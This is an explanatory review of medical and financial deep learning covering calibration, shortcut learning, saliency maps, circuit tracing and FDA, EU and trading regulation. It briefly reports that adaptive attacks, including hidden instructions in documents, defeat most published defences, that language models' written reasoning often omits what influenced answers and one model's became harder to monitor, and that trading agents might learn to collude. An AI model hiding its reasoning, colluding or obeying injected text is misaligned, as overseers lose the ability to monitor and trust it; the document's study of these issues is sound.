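Larger models have not solved this problem. General-purpose models are similarly vulnerable to text, such as instructions hidden in a document. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally appeared to stop nearly every attack. A defence therefore needs testing by people who know how it works and are trying to break it.

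### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If it gives a group of patients a 20% probability of pneumonia, about 20% of them should have it. Doctors need well-calibrated probabilities to decide whether a risk is high enough to justify treatment.

Calibration can fail even when the model recognises the disease equally well everywhere. Suppose a model is well calibrated at NIH, where 1.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and a hospital with Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2% starts using it. If the rate is the only difference, we can correct the model's estimate like this:

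new odds = old odds × (odds of pneumonia at the new hospital / odds at the old one)

The odds of pneumonia are about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, so correcting for the difference multiplies the model's odds by about 43. A patient the model gives a 5% probability of pneumonia actually has a probability of about 69%. The model still ranks the patients in the right order, so the error does not lower its AUC.

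Zech and colleagues found that their NIH model was badly calibrated at Mount Sinai, and vice versa. The sites differed in disease rate and also in labelling. Their program for labelling the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

A hospital can detect poor calibration by comparing the model's probabilities with what its own patients actually have. The correction is often simple. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tended to be overconfident, and that dividing their final scores by a single number removed most of the calibration error. But the right number depends on the data. Two of the eye networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested had nearly the same calibration on all four familiar types of camera but clearly differed on the new one.

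General-purpose models still make many confident mistakes, including hallucinations and the wrong answers that Gemini 3 Pro lost points for in RadLE 2.0, the 2026 radiology test.

### Groups that disappear in the average

A model can perform well on average and still fail for some patients. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that learns to recognise tubes will find many patients with a collapsed lung, but these patients are already being treated, and it may miss those who are not.

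Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with a collapsed lung, of whom 80 already have a chest tube. The network detects the collapsed lung in 76 of these 80 but in only 10 of the 20 without a tube, so its overall sensitivity is 86%. In an emergency department, where new patients don't have tubes yet, its sensitivity would be 50%. External validation could easily miss this, because other hospitals use tubes too.

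In 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues confirmed that a network trained on the NIH X-rays was much worse at detecting collapsed lungs when there was no tube. To test this, someone with medical training had to note which images showed tubes, because the collection's labels didn't mention them.

Results are easier to divide by group when the records already contain the relevant information, such as age or sex, but small groups give uncertain results. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a network for skin conditions and found that accuracy for one of the darker skin types varied between copies somewhat more than chance would explain. They had only 109 cases for the darkest type they examined, too few for a reliable answer.

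Models trained on large collections of scans and reports can have the same fault. Yang and colleagues found in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) that such models were about as accurate as radiologists on chest X-rays overall, but missed disease more often in some groups, including Black women.

### How much do the remedies help?

More varied training data, the usual remedy for shortcuts, works only if the variety breaks the link between the shortcut and the disease. Zech and colleagues' model learned from two hospitals, and the difference between them gave it the shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also warns that adding data doesn't necessarily help. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital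 in a study supply images of patients both with and without the disease. They found that better data improved their models considerably, whereas changing the network's design made little difference.

Recent medical models often lose less accuracy at new hospitals than earlier ones did. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies published between 2022 and 2025. The AUC of a program that detects prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91 on outside data, and the AUC of a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on CT scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90. A model that finds signs of multiple sclerosis had an outside AUC of 0.836 with ordinary training and 0.933 when the researchers added synthetic images to the training data. RADAR, Alibaba's model for abdominal scans, also lost little accuracy at outside centres.

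These drops are much smaller than those in the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies. But six studies is a small sample, and researchers whose models fail elsewhere may be less willing to publish. A small drop also doesn't rule out that a model relies on a shortcut that works at all the hospitals.

Another remedy is an ensemble, which averages the answers of several networks, as Google's eye system did. Averaging cancels out some of their individual mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if some networks rely on a bad cue, averaging them all may be worse than choosing a good network.

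Disagreement within an ensemble can be a useful warning. Two copies of a smaller ImageNet network gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those with objects in unusual settings. For a larger network, the figures were 6% and 25%. But if every copy has learned the same shortcut, they will all give the same wrong answer.

A system can also abstain by passing uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 X-rays, and the 200 X-rays with the lowest confidence scores contain 70 of them. If a radiologist reads those 200, the model makes only 30 mistakes in the other 800, and its error rate falls from 10% to under 4%. At a new hospital, the model's confidence may no longer be related to its accuracy. The 200 X-rays would then contain only about 20 of the 100 mistakes, and the error rate on the rest would still be about 10%.

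Abstention also takes up the time of patients and of the staff the system was supposed to relieve, as in the Thai eye clinics. A hospital therefore has to check, on its own patients, how many cases the model passes to staff and whether these include most of the cases it would have got wrong.

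## Can anyone find out why a network gave its answer?

Hospitals can run all these checks without knowing how a model works, because they only have to compare its answers with what patients turn out to have. But the comparison can mislead when a patient's outcome depended on how doctors treated them. The best-known example involves pneumonia patients.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one group of patients, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight.

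The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but the researchers noticed that one of its rules said patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would send them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

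An ordinary test could not have exposed the problem. The patients in the test set had received the same intensive care, so a model that had learned the rule scored better. Records from other hospitals would probably have contained the same pattern.

The researchers assumed that the networks, too, had learned that asthma was protective. They knew several ways to fix this, such as leaving asthma patients out of the training data, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned this about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

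### A model that doctors can edit

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a more flexible kind of readable model. It gives each fact about the patient a score and adds up the scores:

log odds of death = baseline + score for age + score for temperature + score for asthma + …

The score for age can follow any curve, not just a straight line, and a doctor can see it on a graph. The model also has scores for ten pairs of facts, such as age and cancer together.

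Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. In the published model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other scores are zero, the total is −0.85, or a risk of about 30%, and the doctor can see how much each fact contributed.

On 4,352 test patients, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The AAAS conference summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says the model was as accurate as the best networks the researchers had trained on these data in the 1990s.

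The new model had learned the asthma rule as well. Its graphs also showed two patterns that the original project had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. Another graph led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because hospital staff had entered normal rates as zero.

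Readable models still have limits. The graph shows that the asthma score is suspicious, but the data can't show what it should be, since few of these patients went without intensive care, so a doctor has to redraw the graph using other knowledge. Doctors noticed this score because it contradicted what they knew, but they could easily overlook a wrong score that looked plausible. The more facts a model uses, the harder it is to read. A second model, which predicted whether patients would soon return to hospital, used 3,956 facts about each patient, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the largest scores for three patients.

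### How a saliency map works

Scoring each input helps only when the inputs are facts people can name, such as age or temperature. A score for a single pixel in a photograph would mean nothing to a doctor, so for pictures researchers often use a saliency map, which highlights the parts that most affect a network's answer.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculate one as follows:

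1. Run the picture through the trained network and pick a category, such as "dog".
2. Use backpropagation to find how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation is the same as in training, except that it continues back to the pixels and leaves the weights alone.
3. Ignore the signs of these slopes. For a colour picture, keep the largest of each pixel's three values.
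4. Display the results as a picture, with the largest values brightest.

A tiny network might take three pixels as its input. If the first pixel is brighter than the second, the network doubles the difference; otherwise it uses zero. Its score is that number plus a tenth of the third pixel's brightness.

| Pixels | Score | Slopes | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.45 | 2, −2, 0.1 | 2, 2, 0.1 |
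| 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.1 |

The first map correctly highlights the first two pixels, but doesn't show that the network compares them. The second map highlights only the third pixel, although the other two cause the low score. Those two aren't highlighted because the map shows only the effects of small changes, and a small change to either would make no difference.

Saliency maps do contain real information. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, although they had trained their network on images labelled only with category names. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the contest winner, which had learned from images with the objects' locations marked.

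Knowing which parts of an image a network used is not enough to explain why it gave its answer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps of these parts for a photograph of a husky. The map for the category "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

### Maps that barely depend on the network

Later methods produced cleaner maps. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative slopes to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels, and its maps often trace the object's outline neatly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps reflect what a network has learned.

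"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested maps that are meant to show which parts of an image led to a network's answer. It replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down. A map that explains the network's answers should change completely when this happens. The maps made from plain gradients did change, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map even after all the weights had been replaced.

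In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that the network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and someone looking at the map could have thought the network had learned to recognise digits. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without training. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", even if the network didn't use it.

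Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures may explain part of this result. If a picture contains a single object in the middle, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the network. They put photographs from two groups of objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

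So guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, at least when the picture contains something irrelevant. But a doctor usually sees one map of one scan and has no random network to compare it with. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing a test based on this comparison is a weak requirement.

### Do the maps reveal mistakes?

The usual reason for showing doctors a saliency map is that they will notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea on a large scale in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on chest X-rays from NIH and tried them on new X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many mistakes to detect.

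For each map, they calculated how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

concentration = share of the highlighting inside the chest / share of the picture that the chest takes up

If the chest takes up 60% of the picture and contains 90% of the highlighting, the concentration is 1.5. For the convolutional network at NIH, the probability that a correct flag had a higher concentration than a false one was 0.48, about the same as guessing. The probability that a correct flag had a higher confidence score than a false one was 0.65.

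In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping only the most confident half reduced it to 42.1%. Confidence was a better guide than the maps, but still a modest one, and combining the two brought no meaningful improvement at any site. A warning system that used both and was tuned at NIH worked worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone, because the relation between map concentration and mistakes had reversed there.

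The maps in the main analysis passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, so they reflected what the networks had learned. They failed to reveal mistakes because a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, and the map highlights the chest whether or not the disease is there.

This study measured only one property of the maps, and no radiologists took part, so it can't rule out that an expert would notice something else. But the maps' highest points fell on the actual finding in at most 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists had marked. Maps of three-dimensional scans can be worse still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged that 37 of 150 maps from a standard network highlighted the right slice of the scan, and that none of the 150 pointed to the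 core of the lesion.

### Should doctors insist on a model they can understand?

Rudin thinks that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that they can understand from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. Even if the two models always gave the same answers, they could base them on different facts.

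She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes were just as accurate. COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, not because it is a deep network. It uses more than 130 facts about each person, so a typing error rate of 1% would leave at least one mistake in about 73% of the forms.

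Her argument is convincing for data of this kind, where each number already means something. The pneumonia model supports it, although researchers took about twenty years to find a readable method that matched the networks. Some buyers will even accept lower accuracy for a readable model. Nautilus describes an insurance company that chose one over a more accurate network because its staff could relate to it.

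The argument is weaker for images, speech and text. Nobody has a short list of rules that finds cancer in a mammogram as well as a network does. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, though she thinks engineers can build some readability into the networks. The eye-screening system IDx-DR partly does this by using separate detectors for signs that doctors know.

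The philosopher Alex John London reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone understood how it worked. In his view, medical knowledge is much less complete than people who demand explanations assume, so a system should be judged by whether careful testing shows that it is accurate and reliable. Regina Barzilay, who develops deep learning systems for mammography, calls the black-box problem "a myth" in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, partly because doctors already use many technologies they don't understand.

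The Swedish MASAI trial fits London's view well, since it produced good evidence about AI-supported screening without explaining any of the program's scores. But the asthma rule shows that the kind of testing matters. The dangerous model would have passed a test on past records. A trial in which the model helped decide who went home could have exposed the error, though possibly only after patients had died. Reading the model revealed the error sooner and put nobody at risk.

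Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a network's accuracy can change with a new scanner. It is hard to predict which changes will matter without knowing what the network relies on, so it has to be revalidated more often than a drug.

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam agreed with London in *The Lancet Digital Health* that validation is important, and criticised the explanations themselves. They argued that current methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. If a map highlights part of a lung, the doctor still has to guess whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or some texture that people can't see, and most people will guess that it responded to what they would have looked for.

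Chapagai and colleagues' results strongly support this claim for heatmaps. They also cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not make up for the harm done by a biased model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes the opposing view, that even approximate explanations can help users understand how a system behaves and make doctors and AI more accurate as a team. That is possible, but somebody has to demonstrate it for each tool.

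Explanations are more useful to developers than to a doctor with a patient waiting, because developers have time to test them. When saliency maps suggested that a network was relying on the left-right markers on X-rays to detect COVID-19, DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the markers.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that make decisions autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This is a reasonable starting point, although a system with an error rate measured in a good trial may be safer than an autonomous one that only provides explanations.

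### Tracing a language model's steps

Researchers have made more progress by studying the calculations inside networks. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to represent the first one's internal numbers as a combination of "features". The second network has millions of features available but can use only a few at a time, which tends to make each one stand for something specific. People then read the passages that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "Texas".

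In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how features influenced one another to produce an answer, a chain researchers call a circuit. In one test, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A more direct route also led from "Dallas" to "Austin". To check the explanation, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

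This is much better evidence than a heatmap because it describes intermediate steps and yields a prediction that an experiment can prove wrong. Rudin's objection still applies, since the second network only approximates the first, but researchers can test on the original model whether the approximation holds in a particular case.

However, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in those the circuits capture only part of what the model does. The prompts were also short, while a hospital record can run to thousands of words.

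Partial knowledge can still be useful, as when Aparin and colleagues reduced Whisper's hallucinations without fully explaining them.

Asking a language model for its reasons would be easier, but its answer can be wrong. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path in the network estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the one, as schools teach it. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, separately from the method it used.

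Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. The text can leave out things that influenced the answer. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

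Even a complete circuit would not explain why training produced it. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI researchers accidentally left some experiments running for days. Their models, which had memorised sums, then learned to add numbers they hadn't seen, long after the researchers would normally have given up. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and the magazine concludes that deep learning has advanced more through trial and error than through understanding.

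### Was Knight's condition met?

Knight's prediction that deep learning would not spread until people understood it better was wrong about medicine. Clinics screen eyes with IDx-DR and Swedish regions use AI to read mammograms, though nobody can fully explain the networks' answers. The prediction was more accurate about trading, where, according to Jonathan Hall, firms used deep learning to find signals and then built those signals into simpler programs.

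Where these systems spread, people mostly measured their results and checked their output instead of understanding how they reached their answers. That is enough for dictating a message, because the speaker can see a wrong word and correct it. It is also enough for mammography of the kind tested in Sweden, where researchers counted the cancers that screening missed and a radiologist still read every image.

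Judging a network by its answers alone is not enough when the user can't see the mistake, as when a blind person asks an app to read the dose on a medicine label. This approach also falls short when the available data can't reveal the mistake. Market crises are too rare to provide a proper test, and hospital records mix up how ill patients were with how well doctors treated them.

Knight's condition can often be met for predictions from hospital records, because readable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones. A hospital that wants to use an opaque model for this should first have to show that it is clearly better than a readable one. For scans, speech and translation, there is usually no readable model of similar quality, so insisting on full understanding would mean giving up systems that have proved useful.

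## What must be shown before such a system is used, and who watches it afterwards?

When people trust a network because of its measured results, someone has to decide which measurements are enough and keep measuring once the system is in use. Medical software regulators check evidence before a product goes on sale. Financial regulators mostly leave firms to test their own trading programs, but require controls that limit the damage if a program goes wrong.

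### Three routes to the American market

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States normally needs authorisation from the FDA, which it can get in three ways:

| Route | Kind of device | What the company must show | AI devices on the FDA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to one already on sale | That it is as safe and effective as the existing device, usually without a new clinical trial | 1,553 |
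| De Novo | New, with low to moderate risk | That it is safe and effective in its own right | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials | 21 |

The FDA's list of AI-based medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology and none used generative AI (Mesko, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). The list may miss some devices because the FDA finds entries by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

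The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route. Once a device has been authorised this way, other companies can compare their own devices with it in 510(k) applications. This saves them from proving the same things again, but small losses in performance could add up. If the FDA accepted a loss of two percentage points of sensitivity each time, the fifth successor of a device with 90% sensitivity would have 80%. In practice newer networks are often better than older ones, but comparison with an existing device doesn't guarantee it.

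### How much evidence the listed devices have

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%), but classed four of these trials as retrospective. Only 12 devices (0.9%) had a trial with a peer-reviewed publication, and some of those trials may have been retrospective. Three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial.

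These figures are probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, which can't include trials that start after clearance. For example, the FDA first cleared Transpara, the program used in Sweden's MASAI trial, in 2018, before that trial began. Many devices without a registered trial have also passed accuracy tests on stored images, and a program that measures kidney volume has little need for a trial that counts deaths. But the true share would have to be many times higher for most devices to have good evidence of benefit.

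### Watching a device after it goes on sale

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals must report deaths too. Such reporting works best for equipment that visibly breaks. When a network misses a cancer, it produces an ordinary negative result. The mistake may go unnoticed for two years, and someone then has to connect it with the software.

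About 6% of 950 AI devices were recalled, nearly half of those within a year of clearance, according to research that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite. Most recalls in a similar sample were for software defects. The recall rate is therefore a poor measure of how often a network misdiagnoses patients when running as designed.

A hospital can check whether its software still works well, but this may take a long time. Suppose a breast-screening centre wants to know whether its software still has a sensitivity of 90%. With 100 cancers, the margin of error is about six points either way, which is small enough to notice a fall to 80%. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, the centre has to screen nearly 17,000 women to get 100 cases, and then wait for the cancers that screening missed to be diagnosed. Several centres could get an answer sooner by pooling their results. They can also watch for signs that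 don't require a diagnosis, such as a sudden change in the share of images the software flags after a new scanner arrives.

### Updating a network without a new application

Retraining can change every weight in a network, so an update may need another FDA review. In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on how makers of AI software can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. The company describes which changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

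For example, the maker of a fracture detector might plan to retrain it every year on X-rays from new hospitals. The plan could require a sensitivity of at least 92% and a specificity of at least 90% for each make of scanner. If the new version passed, the maker could release it without another application. Extending the software to children's fractures would fall outside the plan and need a new review. According to one count reported by IntuitionLabs, 30 of the 295 AI devices the FDA cleared in 2025 had such a plan.

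The plan works only if its tests are good. D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies of a model can score equally on a standard test but perform differently on images from an unfamiliar camera. If a company tries twenty versions on the same test set and releases the best one, its score will overstate how well it performs.

### Software outside the device rules

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps doctors make decisions from the definition of a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

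1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, discharge summaries and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Networks that read scans fail the first condition, so they remain devices. The fourth condition is the closest American device law comes to Knight's, because a company whose software gives reasons a doctor can check may not have to prove to the FDA that the software is accurate. A general-purpose model can easily write reasons, but they may not be how it reached its answer. This doesn't matter much if the doctor checks them against the patient's record and finds that they justify the recommendation. It matters more if the model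 has left out a symptom that points to something else, or if the doctor is too busy to check.

The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. Previously, exempt software could offer only a list of options, and risk scores didn't qualify, according to Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* (2026). The FDA now exercises "enforcement discretion" over software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), such software is still legally a device, but the FDA doesn't expect its maker to apply for authorisation or register it.

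The change can benefit a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests, but not one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. A program can draft a summary of a radiologist's findings, but if it also analyses the image, the FDA will regulate it.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's new guidance changes. Mondaq describes it as more hands-off, while Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) argues that it keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the guidance gives more freedom to general-purpose models that suggest diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results but changes nothing for networks that read scans. The FDA issued it without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH)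 Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

Epic, which makes hospital record systems, has a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool shows the risk of adopting software without such a review. In an outside test, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The FDA would probably treat similar software as a medical device today, because it warns of an emergency within the next few hours.

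Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for the exemption. But whether a product is a device depends on its intended use, so a general chatbot that its maker doesn't market for diagnosis can answer medical questions without FDA review.

### Testing a model like a doctor

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper (FDA, 2026) compares evaluating these devices to training and assessing doctors. A model would first be tested on its medical knowledge, safety and communication. Its maker would then show that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The FDA might have stricter expectations for devices that act more independently or whose mistakes would have worse consequences.

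The second stage would not always require a prospective study, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Possible alternatives include tests on past patients' data and "shadow deployment", in which the model runs on current patients without affecting their care. Shadow deployment can reveal distribution shift, as it did for Google's mammography system in Britain, but it can't show how doctors would respond to the model's advice.

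Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This would be worthwhile only if the monitoring found mistakes quickly, and the present reporting system is badly suited to that. Many devices would also depend on another company's general-purpose model, which could change after the device was tested. For now, the FDA's paper is for discussion and imposes no requirements.

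### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act places broader duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. Makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. They must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure, and collect data on how it performs after sale. Hospitals and other users must assign competent people to oversee it.

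In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. The later date applies to medical devices in general, including most diagnostic software. In December 2025 the European Commission had also proposed removing medical devices from the group to which the duties apply directly, so some of the duties may never apply to them in this form.

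In the meantime, existing EU device law requires a clinical evaluation of medical software, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The delay mainly affects the additional duties on data, logging and oversight.

### Limits on trading programs

American and European regulators are more concerned with what a trading model's orders could do to the market than with its forecasts. They don't require a firm to prove that the forecasts are good, and the AI Act doesn't list trading as a high-risk use.

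Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule has required brokers with direct access to an exchange in the United States to have automatic controls that block orders above a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look like mistakes. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 for breaking this rule. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected its faulty trades, but had not connected the limit to any control that would stop the orders.

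EU rules, in use since 2018, are more detailed. Before using a trading algorithm, a firm must test that it works with the exchange's systems and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. Every year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It needs limits on the price, size and number of orders, alerts within five seconds of a problem, and a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

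A kill switch can't undo completed trades. Knight Capital still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares when its faulty trading stopped, and had to sell them at a loss. Limits that block orders before they reach the exchange are therefore more valuable.

In 2011 American regulators issued guidance asking banks to have their models tested by qualified people who had not built them, and to compare the models' forecasts with what happened. The Bank of England's model-risk principles took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Neither applies to hedge funds, which have more freedom to experiment with trading models.

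### Stopping a whole market

All these tests cover one firm at a time, so they can't show whether many agents would sell together or learn to collude. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for waiting to see what happened with AI. The committee wanted stress tests designed for AI and clearer guidance on managers' responsibility for harm.

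Breeden said in June that the Bank is using its simulated markets to explore whether such agents make new market-wide trading halts necessary. American exchanges already halt share trading after large price falls, normally for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

A stop aimed at AI agents would need a way to tell their orders from others. It could also make matters worse by removing agents that were buying. Even ordinary stops can do harm if investors rush to sell before trading halts. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it twice ended trading early. The simulations could help compare designs, but real investors may behave differently once they know where the limit is.

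Also in June, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. Its recommendations are not binding, so their effect will depend on national regulators.

### Who reports, who pays and who explains

| | Medical software | Trading programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | Accuracy, often on stored images, with clinical evidence for some devices | Safe operation and compliance with limits, but not the quality of forecasts |
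| Reports of failures | Manufacturers and hospitals report serious harm | Exchanges and firms report certain disruptions or suspected abuse to regulators |
| Liability | Doctors and hospitals for negligence, manufacturers for defective products | The firm and its investors bear trading losses, and regulators can fine the firm |
| Explanation of an output | No general duty in the United States | Regulators can ask about strategies and controls, but firms need not explain every trade |

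American liability law partly makes up for the lighter 510(k) review. The Supreme Court has held that premarket approval protects manufacturers from many lawsuits under state law, but that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't. A patient still has to show that the device was defective and caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody can say why a network gave its answer. New EU rules treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

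People who lose money because another firm's trading program pushed prices down usually have no legal claim unless that firm broke a rule. Collusion is especially hard to police because American price-fixing law requires an agreement, and programs may separately learn to compete less aggressively without one.

The AI Act will require makers to design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for the uses it lists individually. Trading and most medical devices fall outside that right.

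### Is a human in the loop enough?

Many of these rules rely on a person who can overrule the system. Whether this makes decisions safer depends on how often the person corrects mistakes and how often they introduce new ones. Suppose software makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 X-rays, and a doctor corrects half of them but wrongly overrules 3% of the 980 correct answers. Ten mistakes remain and the doctor adds about 29, so the total rises from 20 to about 39. If the doctor wrongly overruled only 0.5%, the total would fall to about 15.

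Automation bias lowers the share of mistakes that the doctor corrects. The AI Act requires makers to help overseers stay aware of this risk, but awareness doesn't give them more time or better information. Doctors can add something the software lacks if they know the patient's symptoms, but may add little if they see only the same image and the software's answer. The best test therefore evaluates the doctor and the software together, as in MASAI.

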